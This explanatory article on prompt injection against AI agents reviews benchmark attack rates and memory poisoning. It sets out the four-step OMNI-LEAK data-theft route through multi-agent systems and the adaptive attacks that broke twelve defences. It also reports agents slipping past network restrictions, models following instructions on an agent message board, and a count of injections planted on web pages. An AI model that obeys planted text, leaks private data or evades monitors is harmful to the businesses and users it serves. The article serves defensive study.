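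The 0.1 per cent figure is based on only five successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs, by Anthropic's count. If Gray Swan repeated the exercise with similar attacks, chance alone could easily produce two successes or eight. Anthropic had also left on the filters that block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. When a filter was triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5.1, and about half of the coding runs ended with the older model. The success rate was 0.06 per cent in those runs and 0.07 per cent in the rest, so the switch made little difference.

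Comparisons between developers are less certain. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special protections against injection, but tested OpenAI's model with its safeguards on. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Models also tend to do worse on a benchmark whose attacks were tailored to them, so Anthropic left such models out of its comparison.

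Even for a single model, scores are directly comparable only within one version of the benchmark. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent after fifteen attempts. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8 per cent for the same model and number of attempts. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8 to 6.5 per cent. The benchmark had since gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, so the models had probably not become weaker. A company that compares this year's score with last year's first has to check that the attacks are the same.

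### Attackers that learn

All of these benchmark results come from replayed attacks, which were written earlier, usually against another model, and don't change when they fail. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security, since a model may resist familiar attacks but fail against new ones.

To simulate a determined attacker more closely, Anthropic uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks by trial and error. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against the newest models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26 per cent of attempts succeeded, and Shade succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. On the benchmark's coding scenarios, fifteen replayed attacks together had succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time. A single Shade attempt was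 about thirty times as likely to succeed as fifteen replayed attacks, although the scenarios also differed.

Shade had adapted to the scenarios but not to Fable 5.1, so an attacker who could practise on the model itself might do better. But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and that each further attempt increases their risk of detection. The 9.26 per cent figure is for the model without Anthropic's injection detectors, which lowered it to 2.05 per cent.

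Shade also reverses the order of the models. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the replayed attacks but worse against Shade, which succeeded in only 2.68 per cent of attempts against Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. A buyer looking for the most secure model would therefore choose differently depending on which test they used. These Shade rates are for models with step-by-step reasoning switched on. Gray Swan discovered that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had in fact used reasoning.

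OpenAI tests with its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. Its indirect injections succeeded against Astra 0.21 per cent of the time, down from 3.77 per cent for the earlier model. However, OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, and a model may well do best against the kind of attacker it was trained against. Gray Swan's 8.5 per cent comes from attacks written by people outside the company, but it allows for fifteen attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.21 per cent.

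Results for browser agents depend heavily on the safeguards around the model. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. According to Anthropic's September card, browser attacks that the company first developed against the older Opus 4.7 still succeed against more recent models when no additional safeguards are running. Safeguards therefore probably contributed to the Opus 5 result.

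Model developers have given less attention to office work. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, consists of long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model's first known failures came in tasks that resemble real office work. However, PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such failures, and one successful attack does not show how often attacks succeed.

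The main results with a known number of attempts are as follows:

| Reported by | Model | Kind of agent | Attempts | Attack success | Could the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, tools, graphical interface | 15 per scenario | 1.0% | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Coding, tools, graphical interface | 15 per scenario | 4.8% | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tools, graphical interface | 15 per scenario | 8.5% | No |
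| Anthropic | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Coding, tools, graphical interface | 15 per scenario | 9.2% | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | To the scenarios, but not to this model |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.68% of attempts; 27 of 40 scenarios | To the scenarios, but not to this model |

These models are recent, but not all of them are still the newest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

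### From one attempt to many

The percentages in the table count different things. Some give the chance that one attempt succeeds, and others the chance that at least one of fifteen does. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

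If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 14 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, 63 per cent in 100 and 95 per cent in 300.

Failures are usually not spread evenly across agents. Suppose 100 companies each run an agent, and one agent always follows a certain planted instruction while the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1 per cent. An attacker who sends 100 copies of the instruction to one company picked at random has only a 1 per cent chance of success, but an attacker who sends one copy to each company is certain to succeed once. The same average can mean very different risks, depending on whether the failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few places.

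Shade's successes against Fable 5.1 were heavily concentrated in some scenarios. In nine of the 40 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. If each attempt had an independent 9.26 per cent chance of success, the probability of that happening in a given scenario would be 0.9074<sup>200</sup>, or about four in a billion. Some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others, and Shade's attempts within a scenario are probably similar, so when one fails the next is likely to fail too. For a company with a single workflow, the average success rate matters less than whether that workflow is more like the 31 scenarios where Shade succeeded at least once or the nine where it never did.

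An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the same pattern with a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports results from February 2026 in which a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99 per cent by the 24th attempt. The measured rate was 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

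The formula therefore overstates the risk when an attacker repeats similar attempts on one target. It can understate the risk when the attacker learns, because someone who notices that an agent ignored one wording but acted on another has a better chance next time. Once an attack works, the attacker can also reuse it. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which compromises every agent that follows it. Because many companies use the same few models, their agents can fail together, whereas a thousand employees reading the same email would not. Detection lowers the risk, since a company that notices the third attempt can block the sender before the thirtieth.

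### Content that stays in memory

Most tests end when the agent finishes its task. But content stored in an agent's memory can affect later tasks, so a test of memory needs at least two sessions. In the first, the tester gets false content into the memory. In a later session, the tester gives the agent an unrelated task and checks whether the false content changes the agent's behavior.

In a March filing to NIST, Anthropic (2026) explains that this is hard to defend against because scanners have cleared the original document long before the agent acts, and the harmful action looks like ordinary reasoning from the agent's own notes. Anthropic says it based this threat, like the others in the filing, on its own research and red-teaming, not on observed incidents.

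The published experiments mostly show that attackers can plant false records in an agent's memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which reviews 116 papers, cites a 2025 experiment called MINJA in which an attacker who could only send queries to an agent inserted false records into its memory with a 98.2 per cent success rate. Another team in the survey found that planted records can redirect an agent's actions across tasks. The MINJA figure measures only insertion, and for a record to cause harm, the agent must also retrieve it during a later task and act on it.

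A stored record can cause harm even if the agent rarely retrieves it and rarely acts on it, because both steps can recur. Suppose, using invented rates, that the record comes up in one task in ten and the agent acts on it in one of five such tasks. The chance of harm is then 2 per cent per task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of harm at least once in 100 tasks is 87 per cent, although the attacker planted the record only once. There is no standard way to measure the real rates. Chu found no benchmark among the surveyed papers that tests attacks across sessions. The survey's search ended in April 2026 and one person classified all the papers, so a suitable test may exist outside it. The system-card results above can't supply these rates because they come from single tasks.

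### One agent misleading another

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a common arrangement in which an orchestrator agent receives the user's request and delegates parts of it to specialised agents. One searches a staff database, and another sends emails. The database has a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers. The database agent can read the private table only when the current user is authorised to see it, so an unauthorised attacker can't get the numbers by asking for them directly.

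The attacker instead writes instructions into a text field in the public table. The leak then happens in four steps:

1. A user with access to the private table asks an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in.
2. The database agent reads the planted text while looking up the answer, and fetches the social security numbers with that user's rights.
3. Its reply leads the orchestrator to ask for an email containing the numbers.
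4. The email agent sends them to the attacker.

The access control works as designed throughout. Every agent acts for a user who is allowed to see the data, and the attacker needs to reach only the first agent.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in one version for an attacker who knows how the database is laid out and another for an attacker who doesn't. They combined these with five ordinary questions and three sizes of database and ran each combination ten times, which makes 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a leak only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. The ranges below cover the three database sizes:

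| Model | Runs per leak, layout known | Runs per leak, layout unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest database; no leaks in the others | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Keeping the layout secret made leaks rarer but didn't prevent them, and the size of the database had no consistent effect. The attacks also disrupted normal work. GPT-4.1 answered 92 to 100 per cent of users' questions correctly without an attack and 62 to 78 per cent during one. A company might notice these wrong answers before it noticed a leak.

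Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that withstood every attempt to steal data by email. Naik and colleagues describe it as withstanding every attack, but it sometimes failed in a variant without the email agent, where the attack was meant to make the model copy the private data into the public table. Sonnet 4 did so about once in 78 runs with the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 with the larger ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that its training may have made it wary of suspicious emails in particular.

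They also ran this variant on the database agent without the orchestrator. GPT-4.1 copied the data once in 167 to 250 runs alone and once in 42 to 63 with the orchestrator. Sonnet 4 never copied it alone. The orchestrator made leaks slightly rarer for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company therefore can't predict from separate tests of its agents how they will behave together, or even whether the combination will be more or less secure.

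In another experiment, Naik and colleagues showed how an attack can pass from one agent to another. They combined their most robust model, Sonnet 4, with their most vulnerable, GPT-4.1 mini. With Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini below it, an attack succeeded once in 6 to 16 runs. With the roles reversed, no attack succeeded in four of the six conditions, and at most one in 84 runs did in the other two. In the first arrangement, GPT-4.1 mini had reworded the planted instruction, so Sonnet 4 received an ordinary-looking reply without the original text. Sonnet 4 might have recognised the attack if it had read the database entry itself.

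Naik and colleagues calculate that at a rate of one leak in 500 queries, a company of 100 people could lose its data within five days. This assumes that every employee can read the private table and asks one question a day that touches the poisoned entry. If the queries are also independent, the chance of a leak by the fifth day is 63 per cent. In a real company, most questions would miss the entry and most employees couldn't read the private table. All five models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The route through the agents depends less on the model, because any orchestrator that sees only a summary can't see what the summary leaves out.

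The newest evidence on agents influencing one another comes from OpenAI's card for Astra. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task on a computer without internet access, where they could find a simulated message board for agents. Messages on the board encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. Astra engaged in 27 per cent and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52 per cent figure does not estimate how often Sol would follow such instructions in ordinary use. OpenAI also lists models' awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment evaluations, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual.

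### Exposure and permissions

All these tests place hostile content where the agent will read it, so they don't measure how often a working agent encounters such content. That frequency can matter more than the attack's success rate. Suppose an agent reads 20,000 documents a month and follows one planted instruction in a thousand. If one document in a hundred is hostile, the agent reads 200 hostile documents a month and follows an instruction from one about every five months on average. If one in a million is hostile, the average interval is about 4,000 years. Better laboratory tests would not narrow that range, because the share of hostile documents depends on what attackers do and who can write to the agent's sources.

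Testers also choose the agent's permissions. To measure whether an agent will make an unauthorised payment, they must give it a payment tool. A company may have given its agent no such tool, or one much more powerful than the tester imagined. Scoring rules also differ from a company's interests. Naik and colleagues counted a run as a failed attack if the social security numbers went to the wrong address, but the employees would still have lost their privacy.

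In its filing, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving. It adds that companies in regulated sectors can't make informed decisions about risk without standard ways to test how threats such as prompt injection affect their own uses of agents. Until such methods exist, a company can plant instructions in the content read by a copy of its own agent, with the same tools, accounts and approval rules. Two companies whose agents have the same attack success rate can still face very different losses, depending on what each agent can access and do.

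## Laboratory tests of defences

A company can try to stop a planted instruction by using a model trained to ignore such instructions, filtering what the model reads, or limiting the agent's actions regardless of what it has read.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives an example for comparing all three. An agent manages a mailbox and receives a spam email with an instruction to collect the mailbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. Suppose an employee has asked this agent to summarise the week's supplier emails and save the summary in a reports folder, and the spam email is among them.

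### One hostile email, three defences

Defences such as Meta SecAlign train the model before the email arrives. Researchers build examples in which a user's request comes with a document containing a planted instruction, then adjust the model until it carries out the request and ignores the instruction. When the agent opens the spam email, the model still reads the planted instruction but is less likely to request the forwarding. If it does request it, the defence has no other way to block it.

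A filter is a separate program, often a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It scores the email, and the harness withholds the email if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also withholds more genuine mail. Some filters examine the agent's behaviour instead of the email's wording. MELON runs the agent a second time with the employee's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent still tries to forward the mailbox, MELON attributes the attempt to the email and raises an alarm.

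Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, describe a limit on tool calls. With the same email, it would work like this:

1. Before the agent opens any email, the model drafts a list of the tools, files and network destinations the task requires. It has seen only the employee's request, so the spam email can't influence the list.
2. The employee checks and confirms the list, which allows the agent to read the mailbox and write to the reports folder. The company's permanent prohibitions, such as a ban on opening stored passwords, override anything on it.
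3. The agent reads the spam email, and the misled model requests a call to the email-sending tool.
4. A program outside the model compares the call with the rules. It would let a listed call through and block a prohibited one. Sending email is neither, so the program pauses the agent and asks the employee.
5. If the employee refuses or doesn't answer in time, the program blocks the call, and the agent can go on with the summary.

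The model has failed here, but the mailbox is safe as long as the employee refuses. Step 4 would also be the same no matter how the attacker had worded the email.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In their developers' own tests, many filters and training methods had stopped nearly every attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and none of them held. Attack success rates rose above 90 per cent for most. Ten of the defences address prompt injection:

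| Type | Defence | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or markers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test of the agent or the input | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
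| Hidden test of the agent or the input | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

The other two, which are meant to stop users from extracting harmful information, failed at least 96 per cent of the time. The older reported attack success rates were much lower, at 2 per cent for Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and as low as 1 per cent for Spotlighting.

These rates show what a well-resourced attacker can achieve after many revisions, not the chance that a single email works. Nasr and colleagues wanted to learn whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so they didn't limit the attackers' computing power and let the automated attacker see the filters' confidence scores. The same filters may work well against casual attackers, and Nasr and colleagues still recommend them as one layer among several. However, adaptive attacks also got past combinations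 of filters. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants in a public competition together succeeded in all of them.

Later tests of filters gave mixed results. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, ran Data Sentinel in front of an agent built on GPT-5.1. The agent withstood only 22.2 per cent of attacks, and the filter raised false alarms in 20.9 per cent of harmless runs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, report much better results for a filter that cleans text instead of withholding it. When a tool returns text, AgentSentry reruns the model's next decision with any instructions removed from that text. If the proposed action changes, AgentSentry treats the text as the cause of the original action and lets the agent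 continue from the cleaned version. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, agents completed 76.1 per cent of tasks under attack, and false alarms ranged from 2 to 5 per cent. But Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all of AgentDojo's attacks without any added defence.

Filters can also check tools before an agent uses them. In *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, Song, Dai and Tao (2026) had a model summarise each tool's code and compare the summary with the tool's description. This classified 93.8 per cent of 503 tools correctly. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, and the method requires the source code, which the operator of a remote service may not share.

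All twelve defences in Nasr and colleagues' study work by prompting, training or detection. The study didn't test limits enforced outside the model. Five of its authors also helped to write CaMeL, a system that enforces such limits.

### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that companies design their agents on the assumption that the model will sometimes be fooled. Operating systems already treat programs this way. A phone runs an app without first trying to establish that it is trustworthy, but prevents it from opening another app's files.

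The first principle is least privilege. An agent that only has to save a summary would have no means of sending email, so it couldn't follow the spam email's instruction.

The second is complete mediation, which requires a check on every action. A program called a reference monitor compares each request with a written policy, and the agent must not be able to bypass it. If a company checks the email tool but lets the agent load images from any website, the agent can still send data out through the image requests.

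Some agents need both private data and a way to communicate, so controlling access isn't enough. Information-flow control labels data by source and restricts where labelled data may go. An agent could then email suppliers but not send them anything derived from the payroll folder. The agent must also be unable to change the policy or the monitor, or it could be misled into rewriting its own rules. The design has to allow for people who misconfigure a policy or approve a request they haven't understood.

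Under these principles, the agent can't perform a forbidden action, whatever has misled the model, provided that the policy is right, the monitor works correctly and every action passes through it. One objection is that capable agents will find a way past any barrier. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident at OpenAI in which agents got past network restrictions by using a shared software service. It attributes the failure to incomplete mediation, meaning that the restrictions didn't cover every path, rather than to the use of restrictions itself. That is a reasonable diagnosis, but the incident also shows how easily even an AI developer can overlook a path.

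### How well enforced limits work

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) separates planning from reading. One model turns the employee's request into a short program without seeing any emails. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the emails and returns text for the program to use. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks those records before each tool call. The spam email could still distort the summary, but it couldn't make the agent forward the mailbox, because the program has no step that sends mail.

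*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* summarises the reported results for the CaMeL defence. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded on AgentDojo. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent without it, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two indirect ways information could still leak.

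Other teams got weaker results. In Kashyap and colleagues' test on GPT-5.1, an agent with CaMeL withstood 54.8 per cent of attacks and completed 77 per cent of tasks. They applied a strict standard, counting an attack as successful if it worked in any of five runs. In 15 of their 126 scenarios, the malicious instruction was also part of the user's request, which CaMeL trusts by design, but those scenarios can explain at most 12 of the 45 percentage points by which CaMeL fell short of stopping every attack.

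*APEX* (2026) describes another system and compares it with defences including CaMeL and ClawGuard. The system's developers adapted attacks to the different defences, and on the cases they selected, the success rate against CaMeL rose from 10.75 to 26.25 per cent. But the adapted attacks were also about twice as effective against an agent with no defence. Of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, CaMeL stopped roughly 74 per cent before the adaptation and 70 per cent after it. In a similar comparison, the share of such attacks that ClawGuard stopped fell from about half to about a quarter.

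APEX turns the user's request into a contract before the agent reads anything from outside. The contract lists the permitted actions and states where each detail of an action may come from. For an invoice, it might allow the amount to come from the supplier's PDF but the account number only from the vendor record. APEX also plants unique dummy values in the text the agent reads. If one turns up in a proposed action, the agent has used information in a way the task didn't authorise, and APEX blocks the action. The attack success rate was zero on five of six benchmarks and 0.56 per cent on the sixth, and it stayed at zero under three adaptive attacks. This is the best result of the group, but APEX's developers ran the tests themselves. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke also had rates close to zero in their original evaluations.

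Progent checks the name and details of each tool call against a set of rules, which a language model writes and can extend during a task. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that, in a retest with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack aimed at the rule-writing model did no better, at 2.6 per cent, but the testers, who build security tools of this kind, acknowledge that their attack may have been weak. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls and reduced the share of tasks completed from 45 to 27 per cent. The loss of usefulness depends heavily on the model and the tasks. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *APEX* reports almost no loss for Progent on AgentDojo, but a fall from 88 to 53 per cent on another benchmark.

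Kashyap and colleagues' own system, Argus, works in the kernel, the part of an operating system that handles every request to open a file, start a program or make a network connection. Argus compares these operations with what the user asked for. It uses fixed rules for the clear cases and a small language model for the rest. It stops only the offending operation, so the agent can try another way to finish its task. Argus reduced attack success by an average of 28.6 percentage points across four models and task completion by only 0.7 points. It did worst when an attack resembled ordinary work. When the attacker's instruction came from a web page, a file or a search result, three of the four models withstood only 20 to 47 per cent of attacks.

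The tests differ in their attacks, models and scoring, so the rows below aren't a ranking:

| System | Test | Attack success, without and with the system | Tasks completed, without and with the system | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Developers' own, AgentDojo | With: none of the kind it covers | 84% and 77% | About 2.8 times the tokens |
| CaMeL | Retest, GPT-5.1 | 97.3% and 45.2% | 98.4% and 77.0% | Not given |
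| Progent | Retest, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% and 4.2% | 45.2% and 27.1% | About 15 times the model calls |
| ClawGuard | Developers' own, poisoned tool descriptions, average of five models | 37.9% and 10.5% | With: 87.4% to 95.1% of the original level, on separate tasks | About 5% more tokens |
| APEX | Developers' own, hostile tool results, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% and 0% | 88.2% and 90.2% | More than most rivals on two of three benchmarks |
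| Argus | Developers' own, GPT-5.1 | 97.3% and 38.9% | 98.4% and 98.2% | 21 milliseconds to start, excluding the language model's checks |

Agents using ClawGuard kept 87.4 per cent of their usefulness, measured by completed tasks, when it refused every action that needed approval, and 95.1 per cent when a user could approve up to three actions per task. But Zhao and colleagues ran their security tests with every approval refused, so the higher usefulness and the lower attack rate come from different settings. A company that allows approvals also has to consider how often its employees would approve an attack.

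### The Rule of Two and human approval

Meta proposes a simpler limit for developers to apply when they design an agent. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

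The rule extends Willison's test for data theft by including any change of state, such as deleting a record, in the third property. For the spam email, the rule gives the developer three options. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to the real mailbox, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

Meta supports the rule with hypothetical designs, not measurements. It acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes and that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail. For instance, a trusted sender can lose control of their account, or memory can bring untrusted text into a session that was supposed to contain none.

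Many useful agents, including the invoice agent, need all three properties. For these, Meta requires supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

The evidence on human approval isn't encouraging. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the danger of approval fatigue, in which people who approve many prompts stop paying close attention.

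A test by Anthropic gives more direct evidence. The software blog Hyrax reports that testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89 per cent of the same commands, and its performance did not decline. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used the comparison to justify making automatic review the default on most plans. The classifier is also a model, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that attacks designed to evade it would succeed more often than these commands did.

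People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, although they may reject many for reasons unrelated to safety. This suggests that agents should ask for approval rarely, and only for actions that matter. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. An employee who sees "Send 4,000 emails to an unknown address" is more likely to notice the problem than one who sees "Allow Outlook?"

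### Better training or enforced limits

Supporters of model training can point to large differences between models. In Kashyap and colleagues' test, attacks succeeded in 8.1 per cent of scenarios against Claude Opus 4.7 with no defence and in 38.9 per cent against GPT-5.1 with the Argus defence running, so switching from GPT-5.1 to Claude would have helped more than adding Argus. Training also leaves an agent free to take unexpected but legitimate steps, whereas CaMeL and Progent prevented many agents from finishing their work.

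Systems researchers reply that a low attack success rate doesn't limit the harm from an attack that succeeds. Attackers can also try again, and Pant and colleagues' theorem means training alone can't guarantee a success rate of zero.

A monitor can guarantee only that the agent stays within the written policy. In ClawGuard, Progent and APEX, a language model writes that policy, and in Argus one judges the unclear cases. Even if enforcement is strict, what the monitor enforces depends on how a model interprets the request. Zhao and colleagues attribute some of ClawGuard's remaining failures to weaker models, which wrote less precise rules.

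A rule that people write for one specific action is more dependable. A payment system that rejects every account not on file will do so whatever instructions an email contains. OpenAI, which trains its models to resist injection, also advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. It says that advisory checks, such as a second model's opinion, should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

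The two approaches can work together, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that a robust model makes it easier for the other defences to work. The disagreement is over what an agent should be allowed to do when its training is the only safeguard. For large payments or the disclosure of customer records, the evidence favours an enforced limit, because none of the filters or training methods that Nasr and colleagues tested withstood a determined attacker.

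### Why the right policy is hard to write

The payment rule is easy to write because the task is always the same. A developer can likewise list a phone app's permissions in advance because the app does much the same thing for every user. An agent, however, may receive a request such as "Sort out any problems in this week's supplier emails." One supplier wants a corrected invoice, another wants a signed delivery form, and a third reports a new bank account. Nobody can list the actions the agent will need before it opens the emails, and once it has opened them, an attacker's email can influence that list.

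ClawGuard and APEX avoid that influence by fixing the rules first, but this limits the tasks they can handle. *APEX* acknowledges that its contracts can't fully express tasks such as carrying out the to-do items in an email. To support such tasks, a company would have to specify who may give the agent instructions and which actions those people may authorise.

Even a clear instruction is hard to turn into a rule that a program can enforce. A monitor enforcing "Don't share sensitive data" has only a tool call with a recipient and an attachment to work from, and whether a price list is sensitive depends on who receives it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a translation as correct when the instruction and the formal policy permit and forbid the same actions in every situation the agent could reach. No program can check this with certainty, because ordinary language is ambiguous.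 If a language model does the translation or the checking, its errors become part of the policy.

Some defences track data by attaching labels to it. When a model combines twenty emails into one summary, the system must assume, to be safe, that the summary contains information from all twenty, so the summary receives all their labels. After a few more steps, almost everything carries every label, and a strict policy blocks nearly all useful work. The company can allow exceptions, but someone has to authorise each one. A digital signature can confirm where a document came from, but not that its contents are true.

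A policy that is too narrow interrupts legitimate work and produces more approval prompts, which people read less carefully. OpenAI warns that these interruptions can also push employees towards tools with less oversight. A policy that is too broad lets an attacker carry out an attack using only permitted actions.

Some harm is possible even under a policy that fits the task well. Zhao and colleagues examined the attacks that still succeeded against ClawGuard with GPT-5.4 in one benchmark. In six of them, the planted text had changed the agent's judgement, for example by biasing a score or slanting a document, so there was no suspicious tool call to block. The spam email in the supplier mailbox could do the same. Even if the agent can't forward the mailbox, the email may lead it to include a false statement in the summary, which it then saves in the folder the employee chose.

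## Measurements of the web pages, tools and add-ons that agents read

In real use, how often an agent encounters planted instructions depends on what people have put in the pages, tools and add-ons it reads. Researchers have begun to count these instructions, mostly on public web pages because anyone can inspect them.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half held 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, individual websites). They also queried Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected machines and so find servers that no page links to.

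Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions, which they built by swapping verbs and nouns in known examples, and found 31,206 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, examined them in context and kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to an automated system. However, they counted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page, without further review, because there is ordinarily no reason for a header to contain such phrases.

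After review, 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages remained. Fewer than half of the matches in the Common Crawl part passed the review, so a company that uses only keywords to scan what its agents read should expect many false alarms.

In the Common Crawl part, site operators had placed 80.6 per cent of the injections on their own websites. Another 17.6 per cent were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job postings, and only 1.8 per cent were in comments and similar contributions from users.

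Many of the operators were trying to keep AI systems away from their content or to expose them:

| Apparent aim | Injections | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random numbers or repeat a word endlessly |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 | Do not train on this page or reuse this profile |
| Detect bots | 3,096 | Include a telltale phrase in a job application |
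| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system's instructions or passwords |

An injection can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total. The first row also includes protective messages. One example combines a request for random numbers with a claim that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property. The site's owner probably sees the numbers as protection, but they are a nuisance for a company whose agent reads the page.

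The injections are repetitive in their wording. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95 per cent of all the injections. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

### Where the instructions are hidden

About half of the injections are in HTTP headers. Together with those in code comments, page metadata and similar places that browsers never display, they make up 70 per cent of the total. The other 4,608 are in ordinary page elements. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded those pages in a browser in January 2026, only 236 injections were visible. Another 2,703 were hidden, for instance by text in the background colour or behind another element. In 1,583 cases, the instruction was gone or the site had shown the automated browser a different version. The remaining pages didn't load.

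The harness determines whether a hidden instruction reaches an agent. If the web tool extracts only a page's text, it discards the headers, so injections in them never enter the context. If it passes on the server's full response, the model receives those injections too.

The injections seem durable when traced back in time. Khodayari and colleagues looked up the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, and of those with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8 per cent already contained an injection. But this sample leaves out pages whose injections had been removed by October 2025. The injections seemed less durable in the January check, which found that about a third of those in page elements were missing after about three months.

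### Would a model obey them?

Khodayari and colleagues put 100 differently worded prompt injections on separate pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. The models ranged from one with 0.8 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each model received every page in four forms, which made 5,200 runs, and a person checked each answer.

| Form of the page | Followed the injection | No usable answer |
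|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, with the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
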